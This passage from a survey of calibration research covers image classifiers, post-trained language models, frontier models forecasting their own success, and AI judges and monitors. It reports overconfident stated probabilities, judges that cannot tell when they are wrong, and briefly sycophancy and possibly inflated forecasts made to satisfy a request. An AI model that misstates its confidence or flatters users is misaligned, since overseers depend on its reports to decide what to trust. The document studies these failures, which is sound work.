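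Safety designs often involve this kind of choice. In the off-switch game, for example, a robot with the right average but too small a variance will consult people too rarely. Classifiers are commonly designed to abstain when epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that engineers often set the threshold so that the classifier abstains on the most uncertain 5% of familiar inputs. This rule uses only the ranking of the inputs, so it would still abstain on 5% if every input became easier or harder.

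Johnson and colleagues' theorem implies that the value of a practice toss also follows from a point forecast, namely the probability of two heads. Defenders of point forecasts could cite this, but it means that a calibrated forecast of one outcome is not enough, and checking the extra forecast still requires pairs of outcomes.

### Outcomes that happen only once

Repeated outcomes are easy to get when the outcome is a person's judgment, since an analyst can ask several people. They are also available when a small model learns to imitate a large one, because the large one can answer the same question many times. But Ahdritz and colleagues point out that health outcomes happen only once per patient. A doctor can't observe whether the same patient, in the same condition, would have survived a second time.

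Pairing two similar patients doesn't fully solve this, because their outcomes reveal only the variation in risk that they share. If the hidden types in the clinic were unrelated to anything the doctor could match on, the paired outcomes would look like independent coin tosses and suggest a variance of zero. Matching therefore tends to understate the model's ignorance, which is the more dangerous error for a safety check.

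Human labels that are not independent have the opposite problem. A doctor who sees a colleague's diagnosis may go along with it, and their agreement makes an ambiguous scan look like a clear one that the model failed to interpret. Even independent labels record only doctors' opinions. If most doctors misread a certain kind of fracture, a model can be second-order calibrated to those opinions and still be wrong about which bones need a cast.

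For an AI agent, a simulator can sometimes supply the repeats. In the earlier example, a guardrail gave each of 10,000 actions a 1% chance of harm, but 100 of them were certain to cause harm and the rest were harmless. If engineers ran every action twice in a faithful simulator, about 100 would cause harm both times. If every action instead had an independent 1% risk on each run, only about one would. The second run would therefore show that the 1% estimate reflected missing information about the actions, and nobody would have to guess which group of actions to examine. But this works only for harms that the simulator reproduces. If an action's harm depends on how people or institutions respond in the real world, engineers may have only one outcome to observe.

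## Experiments on neural networks and language models

Researchers have thousands of labelled photographs and quiz questions with known answers, so they can change one thing about a model, or about the cases it handles, and measure how its calibration changes. These experiments show how far a calibration result carries over to another model, another set of cases or another way of asking.

### How image classifiers became overconfident

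In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. By 2017 networks were much larger and more accurate, but Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that their probabilities had become poorly calibrated. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on the photographs of CIFAR-100. LeNet's confidence, the probability it gave to its top-ranked class, was on average close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

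Across six image datasets and four document datasets, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. It was below 1% only for house numbers and Reuters news stories, where the networks misclassified 2% to 3% of cases.

To look for causes, Guo and colleagues trained ResNets that varied only in depth, and then ResNets that varied only in width. ECE rose substantially with both depth and width, although larger networks tend to make fewer classification errors. They also tested weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. ECE kept falling as they increased the penalty, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. But the best image classifiers of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as their predecessors.

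The way networks are trained suggests an explanation for this miscalibration. Training reduces the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. A large network soon classifies nearly every training image correctly, but it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network still makes mistakes on new images, and it becomes more confident in those too. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images rose. This pattern explains how accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved what causes miscalibration.

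### Temperature scaling

The same paper popularised a very simple correction. Before it outputs probabilities, a network computes a score z for each class, known as a logit. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 1. With T = 1, which leaves the network's output unchanged, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2 they become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The analyst picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases.

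For a yes-or-no question, the method divides the log-odds by T. If a network gives its answers 95% on the held-out cases and they are right 80% of the time, then

T = ln(0.95/0.05) / ln(0.80/0.20) = 2.94 / 1.39 = 2.12

The same T lowers a forecast of 99% to 90%, even if the held-out cases contained no forecast that high. A single number can therefore correct a network only if the network's overconfidence follows roughly the same pattern at every level of confidence, as it did in most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested. For comparison, they also tried matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other.

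| Network and data | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | failed to converge |
| Document network, 20 News | 8.0% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Document network, Reuters | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Matrix scaling made the ResNet's calibration worse because, with 100 classes, the researchers had to fit 10,100 parameters using only 5,000 held-out images. Sampling noise probably accounts for part of the small errors that remained after temperature scaling.

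The basic result has held up. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, a 2025 paper, reports that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.5% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. Guo and colleagues had reported a fall from 4.6% to 0.8%.

### Newer networks

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families to see whether larger and more accurate networks are always worse calibrated, which would make confidence figures less trustworthy as AI progresses. The most recent designs, including Vision Transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on altered ones.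 The amount of training data did not explain the differences. For one model, expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling was 0.0185 whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million.

Minderer and colleagues also found that changing the number of bins could reverse a conclusion. Within one model family, after temperature scaling, more accurate models looked better calibrated with one number of bins and worse with another, because the noise in ECE depends on accuracy.

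*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three still newer designs were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so ConvNeXt became slightly better calibrated than the older network.

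It is unclear why the newer networks are underconfident, because they differ from older ones in architecture, training data and training method all at once. The pattern depended on the task. When Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks on four sets of medical images, calibration no longer got worse as accuracy improved. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers on all four sets, regardless of generation. A network's age, size or performance on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on a different task.

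### When the cases change

All these corrections used held-out cases from the same source as the test cases. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, examined what happens when the source changes. They trained networks and fitted corrections on ordinary images, then tested them on images altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They compared several methods, including

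- temperature scaling,
- an ensemble of ten separately trained networks, whose probabilities they averaged,
- dropout, which averages many runs of one network with different parts randomly switched off, and
- an approximate Bayesian method that treats the weights in the network's last layer as uncertain.

The table shows ECE across all the altered versions of each dataset. A quarter of those versions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

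| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the alterations became stronger. Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but much less than on familiar ones. Ensembles degraded least, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no such improvement, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

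On a third dataset, of clicks on online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated change by randomly replacing some of the information about each advertisement and user. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 without any correction. In a test on DNA sequences, they mixed bacteria that were missing from the training data with bacteria that were included in it. Even the best method was right on less than 65% of the classifications it made with at least 90% confidence.

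The worked example shows why a fitted temperature cannot adapt to new conditions. Suppose that on foggy pictures, the answers the network gives with 95% confidence are right only 60% of the time. With T at 2.12, the corrected confidence is still 80%, so the network is overconfident by 20 points instead of 35. Suppose instead that a network is underconfident, giving 80% confidence on held-out pictures but being right 90% of the time. The best T is 0.63, which raises 80% to 90%. If fog then reduces its accuracy to 80%, the original 80% happens to be right and the corrected 90% is 10 points too high.

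Hekler and colleagues observed this second effect. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the ECE of older networks rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, while that of the newer, underconfident ones fell by between 0.022 and 0.037. Temperature scaling increased the ECE of one newer network, EVA, by 0.018 at the second-highest intensity of image corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. The uncorrected networks did well here partly because two errors cancelled, which may not happen under a different shift.

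Artificial blur may poorly represent the changes that occur when models are in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, such as a new mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. Averaging several models again improved calibration, as did starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. Combining the two gave the best results.

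For single models, the most effective step was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the cases used for fitting the correction, about one for every ten ordinary images. This probably works by pushing the correction towards lower confidence in general, which would also explain why it made calibration worse on familiar cases in several tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off with other methods, and some recent methods designed for distribution shift did no better than simple ones.

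Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether calibration on familiar cases predicts which models will do well under shift. They compared 16 networks on satellite and aerial images, to which they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur. On clear images the average ECE was below 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell from 84% to 15% and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost always because of overconfidence. Even under moderate cloud, any two networks kept their calibration order from clear images only about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

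This conflicts with Minderer and colleagues' finding that the best-calibrated families on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on several altered versions of it. Noise may explain part of the difference, because three of the four satellite test sets had only about 1,000 images and the networks hardly differed on clear images. Noise cannot easily explain the results on two datasets of ordinary colour images. On clear images, networks pretrained on satellite images had an average ECE of 0.023 and general-purpose networks 0.024, but under moderate cloud the figures were 0.44 and 0.25. Calibration on clear images would therefore not have helped anyone choose between the two groups.

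Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles solved the problem for Lehmann and colleagues. Their ensembles consisted of five final layers on one shared network, so the members could easily fail together, unlike the separate networks in the 2019 experiments. A more elaborate Bayesian final layer roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that corrections for networks that process linked items also all share this weakness of temperature scaling. Developers had fitted and tested those corrections on data from one source.

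A correction fitted on one set of cases is evidence only about similar cases. An analyst can sometimes extend it to a different mix of cases by reweighting. Suppose that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and that the held-out set has 900 clear pictures and 100 foggy ones. Overall, 87% of the answers on that set are right. If half the pictures in use will be foggy, the analyst can give the two groups equal weight, which yields an estimate of 75%.

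This reweighting assumes that the held-out set contains every kind of case the model will meet, and that within each kind the answers are right as often as before. If the held-out set has no foggy pictures, no weighting can supply the missing 60%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers, treats such assumptions as separate hypotheses to test. An analyst can also test the correction against one real change by holding out all the images from one hospital or type of camera instead of a random selection, but this doesn't show whether the correction will work for other changes.

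### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, whereas a language model outputs text, and researchers derive a confidence score from it in three main ways.

The first method uses token probabilities. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" as the next token can serve as the confidence in option B. Confidence in a free-form answer is harder to measure, because the probability of one answer may be split among several wordings, such as "New York", "New York City" and "NYC". A variant called P(True) gives the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is right, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence.

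Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the agreement between repeated answers. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme collect many answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning, and count the answers in each group. If 11 of 20 answers to "What is the largest US city?" are Los Angeles, 6 are Chicago and 3 are New York, the confidence in Los Angeles is 55%. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer 20 times. The grouping can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues found the usual automatic method noisy and used a language model to identify the distinct answers instead.

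The third source is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how confident it is. This requires no access to token probabilities, but the response is generated text and may not match them. Because the three sources can differ for the same answer, each needs its own calibration check.

### What post-training does

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, usually with example answers and rewards for answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reviews several studies, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, that found base models were well calibrated and post-trained models were much less so.

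The log loss used to train a base model is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the true frequencies. This is not true of training that rewards preferred answers. If people prefer one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a model gets the most reward by always giving the first, and its probability for that answer moves towards 100%. In a 2025 study, Xiao and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to this kind of collapse. Another study, by Leng and colleagues, found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right.

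Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, six models whose developers had released versions with and without post-training. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence from token probabilities. The table gives averages over the six models.

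| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, without chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training therefore accounts for most of the increase, and the chat format adds a little. Calibration worsened in all six models, but by very different amounts. The ECE of the larger Llama model rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while that of the smaller Gemma model rose from 0.062 to 0.421. The experiment compares finished models, so it cannot show which part of post-training caused the increase.

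Asking for confidence directly did not remove the gap. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the model each of the four options in turn and measured its confidence in that option through P(True), a percentage, or a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". With percentages, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for post-trained ones in chat format. A model that gave 100% to every option would score 0.75, since three of the four are always wrong. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because token probabilities must sum to 100% across all possible next tokens, whereas here the model rated each option separately and could give high confidence to all four.

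### A model's own answers and a user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then changed who appeared to have given the answer. In one version, the proposed answer was in the assistant's turn, as if the model had already given it. In the other, the same answer was in the user's message. The models were more confident in the answer when it was in their own turn. The researchers call this "ownership bias". The table shows the average extra confidence in percentage points. Besides MMLU, it covers GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

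| Models and questions | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six open models, GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure, that models are up to 26% more confident in their own answers, is an average from the top right of this table. With phrases on MMLU, the larger Qwen model was 46 points more confident in answers labelled as its own, while the difference for the larger Llama model was less than 3 points.

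Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore a correction that requires no retraining. On MMLU, it reduced the average ECE of the open models by 0.10 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with phrases. This result is surprising because language models often agree with the user (sycophancy), which would have raised confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right.

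The effect is better supported than that explanation. In the main MMLU test, the researchers inserted all four options, so most of the model's "own" answers were not ones it would have given. One prompt also used "your answer" where the other used "the answer". Because three quarters of the inserted answers were wrong, almost anything that lowered an overconfident model's confidence would have improved its calibration. The effect persisted in the tests without fixed options, which are more convincing on this point.

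Presenting the answers as the user's instead of the model's own does not make the confidence figures consistent either. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between about 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Plots of the results showed no clear separation between right and wrong answers. Lower confidence can match the overall frequency of correct answers better without helping anyone tell which answers to trust.

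A calibration check on a language model therefore covers the wording and layout of the prompt as well as the model. A safety team that measured calibration on answers in a user's message could not assume the same error rate when the model judged its own proposals.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers can train a model to state better numbers instead of correcting them afterwards. In an early example described by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a language model in 2022 to express its confidence in words. More recent proposals change the rewards used in post-training or use the base model's better probabilities to correct the post-trained version.

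*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons about a question. The first figure should estimate the chance that the model will solve the problem, and the second the chance that the particular answer it has reached is right. The second can reasonably be lower than the first, for example when a model that usually solves such problems detects a contradiction in its reasoning. *CALIBER* therefore uses a different training target for each figure.

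Training used mathematics problems, and the tests included three unfamiliar benchmarks: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (both factual questions). Calibration improved on GPQA and TriviaQA for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. *CALIBER* also reports that the models did not achieve this simply by giving roughly the same average confidence every time.

The improvement was incomplete. The reliability diagrams for TriviaQA still departed from the diagonal, and the paper treats SimpleQA separately as a more extreme shift. All three benchmarks consist of questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Better calibration on them is encouraging for similar questions, but it is only weak evidence that a model's estimate of the chance that a proposed action will cause harm is well calibrated.

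## Frontier models' stated confidence compared with results

Researchers can check how accurately a model predicts its own success by asking it for a probability before it attempts a task. Three studies from the second half of 2026 did this with open problems in mathematics, command-line tasks, and a quiz.

### Forecasts made before the attempt

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used unsolved conjectures so that the model could not simply recall an answer. The researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, half of them little known and half moderately well known. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with differential equations, and gave each a probability of success. Copies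 of the model then worked on the list for about three weeks, using web search and computation. A separate copy checked every claimed solution, and every solution that was counted also passed Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step.

Only 87 of the conjectures counted. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. In two more, the researchers' wording left out a condition, and the model solved the faulty version instead.

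The average forecast for the 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine, or 10.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 18.5%.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

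The model's Brier score was 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093, though nobody knew the 10.3% figure beforehand. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as a full proof. On the conjecture it rated at 90%, for example, it reduced the problem to inequalities that it could not prove.

The forecasts were still somewhat informative about which conjectures the model would solve. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher forecast 71.4% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), and guessing would give 50%.

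Confidence can rank cases well and still be wrong as a probability because ranking depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing every forecast by six would lower the average to 10.3% and leave the AUROC at 0.714. Temperature scaling could not make this correction because it can move a forecast of 62% towards 50% but never below it. A workable correction would have to shift all the forecasts downwards, and nine successes provide very little data for fitting one.

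The ranking is useful to a mathematician who has time for only some of the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. But the ratings were far too high to take literally, since a 75% success rate would have meant solving about a dozen of the 17.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) found milder overconfidence on easier work. The study gave three models tasks such as configuring a system or repairing code by typing commands into a terminal. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. The model then attempted the task 32 times. GLM-5.2 is a large model with downloadable weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device.

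| Model | Success on 100 easier tasks | Overestimate | Success on 89 harder tasks | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder tasks, but by less than their success fell.

The repeated attempts also make it possible to check a model's forecast for a single task. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both had a stated confidence of 88% on a task about authenticating users of a web service. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Even if Qwen3.5-9B's true chance of success had been 9%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every attempt.

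### Confidence in an answer already given

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a probability at the same time. Its benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are precise calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

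Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Flash-Lite, for example, came out after Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.227. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

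Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 (82.7% against 76.0%) but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.086 against 0.069. The two models tied on the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Where the results agree and differ

One way to compare the three studies is to check whether a model's forecasts beat a constant forecast equal to its own success rate. The last column below gives the Brier score of that constant forecast. This is a demanding standard because the success rate is known only after the results are in.

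| Model and task | Success rate | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ConfidenceBench | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ConfidenceBench | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| GLM-5.2, easier terminal tasks | 72.8% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, easier terminal tasks | 42.0% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | 10.3% | 0.351 | 0.093 |

Every study found at least one model whose stated probabilities were far too high to take literally. In the two studies that compared models, the weaker ones were generally more overconfident. The quiz was the only test on which any model beat the constant forecast.

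The results may differ because the tasks do. On ConfidenceBench the model rates an answer it has just chosen, and 25% is an obvious figure to give when it is guessing. A forecast about a proof or a terminal task covers many steps that the model has not yet taken, any of which could fail. Difficulty may also matter, since the conjectures were far harder than the quiz. The studies cannot separate these explanations because no model took part in more than one of them. A guardrail's estimate of harm is also a forecast, so the two forecasting studies are more relevant to it.

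### How firm these findings are

The overconfidence is clear even with only 87 conjectures, since the top of the confidence interval for the success rate, 18.5%, is far below the stated confidence of 61.7%. But the sample is too small to determine how often forecasts at a particular confidence level come true. In the 80–89% band, three of eight succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%.

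With ConfidenceBench's 200 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly from 25% to 100% would still have an ECE of about 0.065 by chance. Claude Opus 4.6's ECE of 0.069 is therefore hard to distinguish from perfect calibration, unlike Flash-Lite's 0.344. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each model three times on the same questions, so their margins (±0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6) don't include the variation that would come from writing different questions. Their human baseline is one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so the volunteer's Brier score of 0.105 does not show whether people in general do better or worse than the best models.

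Two arguments settled five of the nine solved conjectures, one settling two related problems and the other three. Khaitan and colleagues therefore sorted the 92 conjectures that were open at the time of the forecasts into 66 groups of related problems and resampled whole groups. The 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance value of 0.5, so the evidence that the model can rank conjectures is weak. The model was still overconfident under this grouping, because it solved at least one conjecture in only 6 of the 66 groups.

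Selecting cases by their stated probability alone does not make a calibrated forecaster overconfident, so the model's overconfidence can't be excused by its having picked conjectures with high estimates. The request is a better excuse, because it called for 100 problems with at least a 50% chance. A model that could find only 30 would have had to inflate its estimates for the rest to comply. This would fit the fact that nearly half of the 87 forecasts were in the lowest band, but it would not so easily explain the forecasts above 80%.

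The terminal tasks came from existing benchmarks, so nobody chose them with confidence in mind. ConfidenceBench's first author wrote all its questions to expose particular weaknesses, and a different mix would change the averages.

The wording of ConfidenceBench's prompt may have pulled answers towards 25 and 75, because it told models that 25 means a random guess and gave 75 as an example. For the conjectures, it is unclear which event the confidence estimates refer to. The paper describes success within one or two focused sessions, but the original list allowed several weeks. Khaitan and colleagues do not give the exact prompts or the effort spent on each problem, and they acknowledge that uneven effort could have contributed to the ranking. If the copies worked longest on the conjectures that looked most promising, the extra effort alone would cause those to be solved more often.

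The terminal study has a similar gap. The request described the task but not the harness, the software that passes commands between model and computer. In separate runs on the easier tasks, GLM-5.2's success rate ranged from 72.8% to 84.2%, depending on the harness. Its average forecast of about 86% would have been nearly right with the best harness.

**Errors in grading.** Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original conjecture. Some of the nine proofs also assume known geometric facts because Lean's library does not yet contain them. A mistake in a formal statement or an assumed fact would reduce the number of solutions and make the model look even more overconfident.

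Grading could have affected the results more on ConfidenceBench, which scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A refusal therefore counts as a calibrated guess, whatever the model would have answered. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and most refusals across the benchmark concerned quotations from copyrighted books. Models also answered the "unknowable" questions correctly more than 25% of the time, which suggests that some of the options hinted at the answer. The models' apparent underconfidence on these questions may therefore be partly due to flaws in the questions.

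### What developers publish

Independent studies like these matter more because developers rarely publish such figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, September 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. None reported calibration, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks. The exception the paper cites is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The paper describes the review as an illustration and says it may have missed isolated cases.

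They argue that the gap is a matter of convention. Calculating a calibration score requires only a stated confidence and a right-or-wrong grade for each answer. Most of the benchmarks in these reports already grade the answers, and a sentence in the prompt can ask the model for its confidence. Many benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a confident guess never lowers a model's score.

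Later system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, do discuss confidence, but in other senses. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 praises the "calibration" of the model's engagement with potentially harmful requests, meaning its tact and timing rather than its probabilities. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rates overall alignment risk as "very low". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These statements are sensible, but none is a calibration result. The "very low" rating, for example, can't be scored because it doesn't specify how often the risk should materialise.

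A single published ECE would not be enough to show that a model is well calibrated, because a constant forecast or tuning by the developers can make it low. Publishing it with a Brier score, a reliability diagram, the number of questions and the exact prompt would make it much harder to misread.

### Whether an AI judge knows when it is wrong

Developers also use language models as judges, which grade other models' answers, and as monitors, which watch what an agent does. If a judge could identify its doubtful verdicts, it could pass those cases to a person.

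*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each model, acting as the judge, picked one answer and stated its confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 |
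| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 |

GPT-4o was right about half the time, no better than chance, but most of its confidence figures were between 90% and 100%. It was still poorly calibrated when the researchers measured confidence in other ways, with an ECE of 0.471 using agreement among ten repeated verdicts and 0.451 using token probabilities. Scores well below 50% on a choice between two answers suggest that the grading also counted unusable verdicts as errors, or that the wrong answers were unusually persuasive, so the largest errors may not carry over to other material. These models are also several generations old. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found extreme overconfidence in every model it tested on another task, judging whether a document is relevant to a search. The judges rated documents too high far more often than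 too low.

Token probabilities can fail even to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found that they exceed 0.999 for nearly any verdict when a model acting as a judge has to answer in a fixed data format. In three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49. They instead examined the judge's written reasoning, for example whether the individual checks support the final verdict and whether the judge cites evidence. This raised the AUROC for the same models to between 0.56 and 0.70, which is better than chance but still a weak predictor of error.

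Another approach is to estimate confidence from the judge's internal activity. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) fits a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal values into a probability, and reports much better calibration than stated confidence or repeated answers gave. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests whether a verdict survives rewording, a single challenge and sustained pressure. These tests can expose an unstable verdict, but a wrong verdict can also pass all three.

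Like other calibration corrections, those for judges can fail under distribution shift. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested this with 13 judges across eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, coding and summarising. For the eight main judges, Platt scaling fitted on one task worsened the Brier score on another in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task worsened it in 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge in the study, had an uncorrected Brier score of 0.232, slightly better than always answering 50%, and corrections fitted on other tasks made its score worse.

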